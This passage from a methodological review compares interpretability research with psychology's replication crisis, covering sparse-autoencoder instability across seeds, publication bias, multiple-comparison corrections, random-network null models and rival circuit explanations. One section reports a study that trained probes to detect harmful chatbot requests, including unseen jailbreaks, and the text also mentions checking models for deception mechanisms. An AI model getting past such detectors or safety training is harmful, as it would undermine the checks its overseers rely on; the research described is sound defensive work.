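Using more seeds only partly solved this. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so even a clearly interpretable feature may not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

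In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE, much higher than Paulo and Belrose reported. But Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser test for a match, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that SAEs with smaller dictionaries share more of their features across seeds.

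The unstable features were also less important. Deleting them made the SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse and had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable ones. The unstable features were often about superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions and 11% of those for stable features.

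Taken together, the unstable features covered roughly the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Similarly, two people can describe the same field with different pairs of directions, one using north and east and the other northeast and southeast, and neither pair is the true one. To test whether this could happen with SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

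An older type of SAE had only 0.3% unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the type in the main experiment. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. A better option was to pool the features of several SAEs and build a new SAE from the features that kept reappearing. After brief further training, the new SAE worked about as well as an ordinary one and was much more stable.

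In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers look for whatever stays the same across seeds and models, and revise their explanation if it turns out to be at the wrong level. They cite earlier work in which a circuit's overall procedure stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, although different components carried it out. This is good advice, but it also makes a failed claim easier to rescue. If a feature does not reappear, its discoverer can always say that the real finding was something more general, so the more general claim needs its own test.

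### The case for studying one model

A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release contains a mechanism for deceiving users needs to study only that model, not a random sample of language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that looks for general laws, and accepts that the problem of generalizing does not arise for the first kind.

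Psychology and neuroscience have long studied single individuals. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments on memory in which he was the only subject. He learned lists of meaningless syllables, waited between 20 minutes and a month, and measured how much less time he needed to relearn them. Psychologists still teach the forgetting curve that he found. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of new events, but he got better with practice at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he did not remember practising. One patient was enough to show that a person can lose the ability to remember new events and still learn a motor skill.

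Psychologists also run experiments on one person by introducing a treatment, withdrawing it and introducing it again. If the person's behaviour changes each time, the treatment is probably the cause. Interpretability researchers can do this much better because restoring an ablated head gives them back exactly the same model, while a person may remember the treatment or get tired.

These designs work well when the effect is large and the conclusion is about the individual or about what is possible. Researchers need some reason to think others are similar before they apply the conclusion to everyone. Ebbinghaus could reasonably expect other people's memories to work roughly like his own. *Steering off Course* makes the same assumption harder to justify for language models.

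Many interpretability researchers want general conclusions. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues hoped that the same features and circuits would turn up in many models, so that researchers could catalogue them as chemists catalogue the elements. If not, they wrote, researchers would need to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year." Automatic tools could reduce this problem by analysing each new model from scratch. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* argues that, to make sense of all the results, researchers would still need a theory of how models differ.

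A researcher who studies a single model still has to sample prompts and, if she uses SAEs, seeds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that statements of uncertainty should cover more than the choice of inputs, and counts variation across seeds, datasets and settings as a source of error. For a model that millions of people use, the prompts should resemble what those people type. If one SAE shows no feature for deception, researchers should train a few more with other seeds before drawing a conclusion, because the first may have missed it.

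## Selective publication of positive results

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to write up and publish positive results more often than negative ones. It can make psychology's journals give a false picture even if every study tests enough people, plans a single analysis and is reported honestly. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem, because the unpublished studies end up in file drawers.

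### A hundred studies of an effect that does not exist

Suppose café noise has no effect on memory, and 100 psychologists each test it with 20 people per group. By chance, about five get a significant result. With groups this small, those significant results have an average effect size (d) of about 0.77, ignoring direction. If journals publish only these five studies, readers see five large effects and none of the 95 nonsignificant results.

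Readers might still find it odd that about half of the five showed noise improving memory. But a psychologist who expected noise to do harm may blame such a result on a problem with the experiment and not publish it either. That leaves two or three papers, all reporting that noise impairs memory by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Nobody has p-hacked, and a reviewer could check every line of these papers without finding a mistake.

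### Where the null results go

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of all the claims in 200 papers were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need about 90% power to reach that rate without any selection. Few power estimates for psychology and neuroscience are close to that level.

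To trace missing results, researchers need a list of studies made before the outcomes were known, because a count of published claims can't show what happened to the rest. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers on nationally representative samples. Applicants must pass peer review and show that their sample is large enough, so a null result from TESS is unlikely to mean that the study was bad.

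Franco and her colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and emailing the researchers when they found none. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and null if it left all or most of them unsupported.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |
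| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |

Null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published ones. Most null results were never submitted to a journal. Among the papers that researchers did write, 59% of those with null results and 64% of those with strong results were published, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't show that journals treat null results fairly, because only 17 null results were written up, and these may have been the most interesting ones. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 believed that nobody would publish it. Another nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two later published weaker studies that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit.

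### Why pooling published studies does not help

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one average. This reduces chance errors, which go in both directions and largely cancel out. But if the missing studies are mostly the ones that found little, the remaining errors go in the same direction, and averaging makes people more confident in the wrong number. Pooling three published café studies with a d of 0.77 each would still give 0.77, but with a p-value well below 0.001.

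*Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) compared 15 meta-analyses with replications of the same effects by groups of laboratories. The replication projects fixed their plans in advance and reported their results regardless of outcome. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 cases, and the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large on average. Three statistical methods of correcting for publication bias made little difference. Ego depletion, which almost vanished in the large replications, is therefore not so unusual.

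In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) objected to the conclusion that the corrections had failed, because it assumes that publication bias caused the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the replications. Something else may have caused part of it. They tried a harsher correction on 13 of the meta-analyses, discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. The mean d fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in eight of the 13 the corrected estimate was still above the replication's.

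They suspect that differences in method explain some of the rest. One project tested whether imagining a friendly meeting with someone from another group makes people more willing to have a real one. Its 35 laboratories were in nine countries, and 34 of them used Muslims as the other group, whereas the studies in the meta-analysis had picked a group to suit each place.

That may be right, but their correction isn't quite the worst case, because it assumes that researchers select only by significance. If they are also less likely to publish a nonsignificant d of 0.05 than a d of 0.4 that just misses the threshold, the published nonsignificant studies are biased upward too. The fall from 0.39 to 0.17 suggests that selection could account for much of the exaggeration. But effects that were larger in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications (r = 0.72), so the meta-analyses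 are a better guide to which effects are bigger than to how big any of them is.

### Counting negative results in interpretability

Nobody seems to have measured what share of interpretability papers report negative results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited the assumptions of ten well-known papers but did not record whether their results were positive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noted "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks, and knew of only two. The scarcity could reflect publication bias, or it could be that few people had tested SAEs on such tasks.

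*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on comparison with a weak baseline.

To get a similar number for interpretability, someone would have to draw a random sample of papers, write a rule for what counts as a negative result, and have at least two people sort the papers by it. The rule is harder to write without p-values. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported a circuit and a list of things it failed to explain, so two readers could reasonably classify their paper differently.

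Even an accurate count of positive results would not show whether researchers hide their failures or just have good hunches. Finding out requires a list of projects drawn up when they start, like the TESS archive. Funders and mentoring programmes have such lists, and could ask everyone on them a year or two later what became of the project.

Null results could well go unpublished more often in interpretability than in psychology. Franco and colleagues argue that researchers who worked hard to get their data should be more motivated to publish a null result. An interpretability experiment can take minutes, so a researcher loses almost nothing by abandoning it.

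A single project can count all its results, including the negative ones. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had AI agents propose and test 141 hypotheses about the activations of models trained on gene activity in single cells, and record every outcome. Of the 111 hypotheses on one main topic, about 27 had positive results, 21 were inconclusive and 63 were clearly negative. Fewer than 15 survived the strictest controls. The agents chose new hypotheses based on earlier results, so these shares are weak evidence of the success rate of interpretability research in general. But a more conventional paper could have presented the 27 positive results and omitted the other 84, which would have given readers a very different idea of how much structure these models have.

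### Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs

A prominent counterexample comes from a Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind had released a large collection of SAEs for other researchers to use, but in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than a much simpler tool.

The task was to detect when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to get past a model's safety training. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

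An ordinary probe on the model's raw activations was almost perfect, scoring 0.999 out of 1 even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help in one way. The features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt included one for question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison. The correction also helped the ordinary probe, which made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues think they might have found the problem without SAEs, though.

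The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They wrote that a single negative result should not change anyone's mind much, because SAEs may be poorly suited to that particular task. They were more concerned that so few studies had found SAEs beating good alternatives. This concern is sound, because publication bias hides failures and so does not explain why successes are scarce.

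Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including conditions with little training data or many wrong labels, where they expected SAEs to help. Adding SAE probes to a researcher's set of methods brought no consistent improvement. ICML accepted the paper, so interpretability researchers can publish null results and get attention for them, at least when the method is widely used. A null result about an obscure method might have been ignored.

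### Easy to post, hard to find

Smith and colleagues posted their results on a forum because they did not consider them a good fit for a paper. An earlier update from Google DeepMind had also collected replications and negative results that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". A forum post does not have to pass review or claim novelty. Preprint servers let researchers release a full paper without waiting for a journal, and workshops often take work that is too small for the main conference. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results and recommends more funding for workshops that encourage them to.

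These outlets should help most with the most common reason given in the TESS emails, the belief that nobody would publish a null result. They help less with loss of interest, since even a short post takes time away from a project that might succeed. Lan and colleagues also point out that such work brings little prestige or career benefit.

Lan and colleagues also complain that the negative results people do share are hard to find. Researchers mention them in blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, where a newcomer is unlikely to come across them and some will eventually be deleted. Lan and colleagues want to collect them on a shared platform.

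Lee is more hopeful about finding failed experiments. Lee argues that leaving them in the file drawer made sense when finding someone else's took more effort than repeating it, but that language models have now made the search easy. Lee has not tested this claim. It is plausible for public posts, but a model cannot find deleted threads or experiments that nobody described.

A null result is also useful to others only if they can tell why it happened. Lee distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method from sound experiments that found nothing, and adds that sometimes nobody can tell which it was. DeepMind's result is ambiguous in this way. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find, or it may have one that these SAEs failed to learn. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. A two-line Discord message saying that SAEs "didn't work" for some task would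 give readers far less information about the cause.

### Choosing what to show within a paper

Researchers also choose which examples to include in a paper, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of features to choose from. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking examples among the field's common pitfalls, and advise researchers to evaluate random or complete sets of data and to report the failures.

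If the model and its SAE are public, readers can look up features that the paper left out, as Ronge and colleagues did with Llama. This gives them a better defence against selective reporting of features than they have against the file drawer.

However, a random sample of features can overstate how interpretable an SAE is in use. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 9,900 are easy to interpret but rare, each active on 0.1% of words. The other 100 are uninterpretable, and each is active on 30% of words. About 99% of the features in a random sample would be interpretable. But on a typical word, about 10 interpretable features are active alongside 30 uninterpretable ones, so three-quarters of the active features are uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often the feature is active.

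Researchers can also be selective without noticing, by ending a project at a flattering point. In a forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe how this nearly happened to them. Their SAE probes at first read only the end of each text and were the best method on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when they let the SAE probes use the whole text, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the end. When they built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. If they had stopped at 19.6%, they could have written a positive paper with correct numbers. They write that they wanted SAEs to win and that promising results had misled them several times, until they tried hard to find a better alternative.

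## Null models and rival explanations

An interpretability researcher can publish a wrong explanation even if she tests thousands of prompts, reports every result and shares code that anyone can rerun. Her method might give a similar explanation for a network that has learned nothing, or a quite different explanation might fit her evidence equally well, and repeating the experiment exactly would not reveal either problem.

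One safeguard is to run the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism sought, and compare the results. The null model can be a network with random weights. The most famous example is a dead salmon, which appeared to show brain activity in an fMRI analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, first presented as a poster in 2009, describes an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in many small cubes of tissue, called voxels. The researchers tested each voxel for a difference between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest, using a p-value threshold of 0.001,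 much stricter than psychology's usual 0.05. They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of 0.001 about 130 will pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values, partly because researchers smooth the images, so false positives can form a cluster that looks like an active brain region. Bennett and colleagues found no active voxels after correcting for the number of tests, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

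All the major brain imaging software packages already offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, between 60% and 75% of the relevant papers used them. At one conference poster session, 9 out of 42 did.

### Testing thousands of features at once

Suppose a researcher tests each of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for an association with sarcasm. Even if none of them is related to sarcasm, about 819 (16,384 × 0.05) will be significant at the 0.05 level.

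The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003, and the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. The stricter threshold may, however, exclude real but modest associations.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the rate at or below 10%, she compares the k-th p-value with 0.10 × k / 16,384, finds the largest k for which the p-value is below this limit, and reports the first k features. The 200th p-value, for example, would have to be below about 0.0012.

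If 200 of the features really are associated with sarcasm, and strongly enough to pass any of these tests, she can expect the following:

| Method | True associations reported | False positives expected |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 200 | 809 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 200 | 22 |
| Bonferroni | 200 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni does best here only because all the true associations are strong. With weaker ones, it could miss most of them.

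These corrections only deal with coincidences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's feature for "the keys" easily passed such a correction, yet removing it did not help the model. A feature can also be associated with sarcasm only because it is often active alongside another feature that is more directly related to sarcasm.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method that accounts for such overlaps. The researcher creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome being predicted. The researcher then trains a classifier on the originals and knockoffs together, and subtracts each knockoff's weight from its original's. If a feature adds nothing, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative differences roughly estimates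 how many strongly positive ones are flukes.

Enkhbayar used the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features on a small Pythia model to try to predict whether 4,096 film-review sentences were positive or negative. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features. At this cutoff, at most 11 features can have had an equally strong negative difference, because the method adds one to their number, divides by 129, and requires the result to be no more than 10%.

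The paper concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim does not follow, because a feature might detect film titles perfectly and have nothing to do with sentiment, and a relevant feature might miss the cutoff for lack of data. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative differences as misleading, although the method relies on chance producing some of these. The 10% guarantee holds only if the knockoffs are good imitations, but they came from a normal distribution, while a typical SAE feature is zero most of the time. The 129 features are best seen as a shortlist for further tests.

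### Probing networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the dead salmon as an analogy for cases where an analysis produces an explanation for a system known to have no relevant mechanism. It cites examples for most of the field's methods, including probes, SAEs and circuits.

Its own example uses BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its weights set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Some patterns in the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. Doing so would have removed the correlations.

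A more stubborn problem is that a random network's activations, unlike a dead salmon's brain scans, depend on the input. The network assigns each word a random list of numbers, but the same word always gets the same list, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "terrible" go with negative reviews. The activations contain information about sentiment because the words do, even though the network has not computed anything about sentiment.

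To find out what training adds, the researchers compared a trained BERT with 100 random ones. They calculated a p-value by counting the random networks whose probe scored at least as high as the trained network's, adding one and dividing by 101, so the lowest possible value was about 0.01. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

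They also repeated an earlier study in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations, but they kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that a model assigns to each word at the start) and randomized the layers above. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was large compared with the variation among random networks. Training the layers therefore added geographical information, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

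BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a nonsignificant difference does not prove that there is no difference. But a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have seen large effects in every layer and could easily have attributed all of them to training.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that people often lump together as fragility:

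| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the luck of the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | 819 SAE features pass by chance |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A researcher looks for a circuit of ten heads, but the behaviour needs a hundred |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both reproduce the model's answers |
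| Mismatch | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can read sentiment, and the paper says that the model uses it |

Larger samples only help with estimation error. A comparison with random networks can expose many mismatches, but not all of them.

Researchers often choose SAE features because they are active when a behaviour occurs, and then ablate or steer those features to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activity on ordinary prompts does not generally determine what such an intervention will do. The basic reason is that if two features always rise and fall together in natural text, no amount of text will show what happens when only one of them changes.

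In an example from Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with 35% probability. Ablating the feature that a standard statistical method ranked first for this task hardly changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but their broader results agree with it. Across four combinations of model and SAE, predictions based on association got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, were right in 91% to 97%. Psychologists have no equivalent of a gradient for a human brain, so interpretability researchers can fix this mismatch much more easily.

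### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model, the model before training, a version with all its weights randomized, and one with everything randomized except the embeddings. They also included a control that gave a word new random numbers every time it occurred, so the model could not recognize any word.

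A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, based on texts in which each feature was active. It then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in other examples had activated the feature. A feature counts as interpretable if the model does this well.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on a one-layer model also found that such scores separate trained from random networks well, so the problem may mainly affect larger models.

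Many of the features in the random networks responded to a single word or word fragment. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The trained networks had such features too, but they also had features that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. SAEs therefore find something in trained networks that is absent from random ones, but the average interpretability score does not show it.

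It is not clear why SAEs do so well on random networks. Language may have the structure that SAEs are designed to find, since most words are rare and only a few ideas come up at a time. Random layers may preserve this structure, and they may also add to it. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in small artificial experiments.

### What a random network controls for

Researchers run a random network with the same architecture as the trained one on the same text and analyse it in the same way. If a finding appears in both networks, training is not needed to explain it, but the finding may still matter in the trained network. For example, a language model has to keep track of which word it is processing, so a feature for a single word could be essential to its computation even though a random network has one too.

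If a finding appears only in the trained network, it must depend on training, but the researcher's explanation may still be wrong. A random network cannot do Wang and colleagues' indirect object task, so any circuit that does it well will beat this null model, even if the researcher is wrong about what its heads do.

A more useful null model lacks only what is being tested. Researchers can randomize a model's layers and keep its embeddings to find out whether the layers add anything. They can shuffle the labels to check whether a probe is just memorizing its training examples. Mahale's random circuits of matching size similarly showed how often circuits would agree if nobody had searched for them.

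### When two circuits fit equally well

Even the right null model may not help a researcher choose between two explanations that both outperform it. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem using a system whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

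If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0, the output is still always right, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. By the same test, so is B alone, and so are A and B together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size. More data wouldn't help either, since the system has only two possible inputs.

A different experiment would help. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output changes to 1. If only B mattered, the output would have stayed at 0. Setting B to 1 similarly shows that A isn't the only component that matters, so only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

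Real networks also have redundant components, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many rival explanations there can be, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

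Méloux and colleagues first found circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues had done. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two possible procedures and looking for places where the network might carry them out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

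The number of circuit interpretations grew with network size. The median network had 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, though only up to four functions.

The largest numbers overstate how many distinct explanations there are. A circuit with one unnecessary neuron counts as a separate circuit, and so does the same procedure in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail. But however the circuits are counted, two different procedures passed the same demanding test perfectly. It is unclear how common this is in language models, which are much larger but also perform far more tasks.

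### A dispute about shuffled cards

The clearest real dispute of this kind concerns a simple task. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take in two rearrangements and output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order. Mathematicians call this operation group multiplication and understand it completely.

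In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks work with matrices. Each rearrangement has a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. These matrices accounted for almost all the variation in the network's input and output weights. But in one network for five cards, the matrix product, a key step in the explanation, accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the hidden layer.

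Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that put card 5 in first place. A typical neuron adds one number for the first rearrangement to one for the second, and the two numbers cancel out exactly when the combined rearrangement puts a certain card in a certain place. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined rearrangement. They wrote that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult" to do interpretability research and be confident in the conclusions.

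Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. For five cards, the network uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and the matrices only swap these points around. This explains both why the weights fit the matrices and why the neurons take only a few distinct values, as the coset account requires. Lan and colleagues cite this as a case where two peer-reviewed papers contradicted each other although both were partly right.

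Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. This test is unusually strict because if the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the program can prove only a low minimum. The program ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee. For the remaining 55%, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too crude, so even this small problem is not fully solved.

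### Psychology's debate about theory and measurement

More data would not have settled the dispute about the cards. Some psychologists think much of their field has the same problem, and that better statistics alone cannot fix it. In 2021, Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argued that psychology has a theory crisis for three main reasons. Psychologists have too few well-established phenomena to constrain their theories, they often don't know whether their measures capture the intended concept, and they can rarely change one mental state without changing others.

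Ego depletion has all three problems. Baumeister and Vohs could object to the task in the failed replication because the theory was not precise about which tasks use up self-control. Nobody could directly measure the supply of self-control. A larger sample would have given a more precise estimate of the task's effect without showing whether the task was the right one.

In 2022, Tal Yarkoni made a related argument against claims much broader than the experiments behind them. One of his examples was a study in which people who described a bank robber's face were worse at recognizing him later. Many laboratories replicated the result with large samples, but they all used the same video. Yarkoni argued that the replications therefore gave strong evidence about that video but little about faces in general. In *The Replication Crisis in Psychology*, Nielsen (2026) goes further and traces the crisis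 to theoretical, historical, political and institutional problems as well as poor methods.

These critics are right that a precise answer to a vague question is of little use, but good theories also depend on reliable statistics. Nobody could have built a sound theory of self-control on the inflated effects in the published tests.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over psychologists on one of Eronen and Bringmann's points, because they can change a single activation without changing the others, at least until the next layer. But they are no better off with concepts. Researchers could settle the dispute about the cards partly because mathematicians had already worked out what the network had to compute. No comparable theory exists for deception, planning or sarcasm. Jacopin, for example, had to split the claim that models plan their rhymes into three claims before testing it.

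### Whether rival explanations matter

One reply is that having several explanations is not a problem. A biologist and a chemist can describe the same cell differently and both be right. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to steer a model may not care which of two circuits is the real one if both work for that purpose.

This is a good defence of explanations at different levels or for different purposes. The matrix-based and coset-based accounts of the cards turned out to be partly compatible in this way. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and type of explanation fixed, so two procedures for XOR that assign different roles to the same neurons are rivals.

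*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours judging explanations by their usefulness, but adds that a useful result still needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. It argues that identifiability matters even more to people who believe in one true explanation, because they need evidence that singles out that explanation.

Rival explanations can also have different practical consequences. Suppose components A and B in the earlier example each let a model give dangerous instructions. A safety team that has found only A has a perfectly faithful circuit, but if it deletes A, the model can still give the instructions through B.

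### From a measured effect to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues argue that the field has good tools for observing networks but no general rules for inferring mechanisms from observations. They propose a series of questions for researchers to ask and revisit as evidence comes in. How much does the result depend on the method of measurement? Are heads, features or larger patterns the right thing to study? Does the model use the information it contains? What does a component do, beyond having an effect? How do the components depend on each other?

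Neuroscientists have run into the same problems. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, but the birds recover after researchers permanently destroy the region. The temporary experiment seems to show that the region is needed for singing, but the recovery suggests that suddenly silencing it also disturbs other regions. Ablating an attention head can similarly mislead researchers when backup heads take over.

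A single intervention may also not show how components work together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, activity in that half soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. By comparing the two experiments, they could conclude that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

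Hu and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough, and they have not tested whether researchers who follow their principles make fewer mistakes. The questions still help find where two researchers disagree. In the indirect object circuit, the disagreement is about why head 10.7 lowers the right answer's score. If the head lowers the score of whichever name it attends to, making it attend to the other name should lower that name's score instead. If it is a backup head, it should begin to support the right answer when the name movers are removed. Both experiments take little compute, and they might show that the head does both.

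## The reforms psychology adopted and what they achieved

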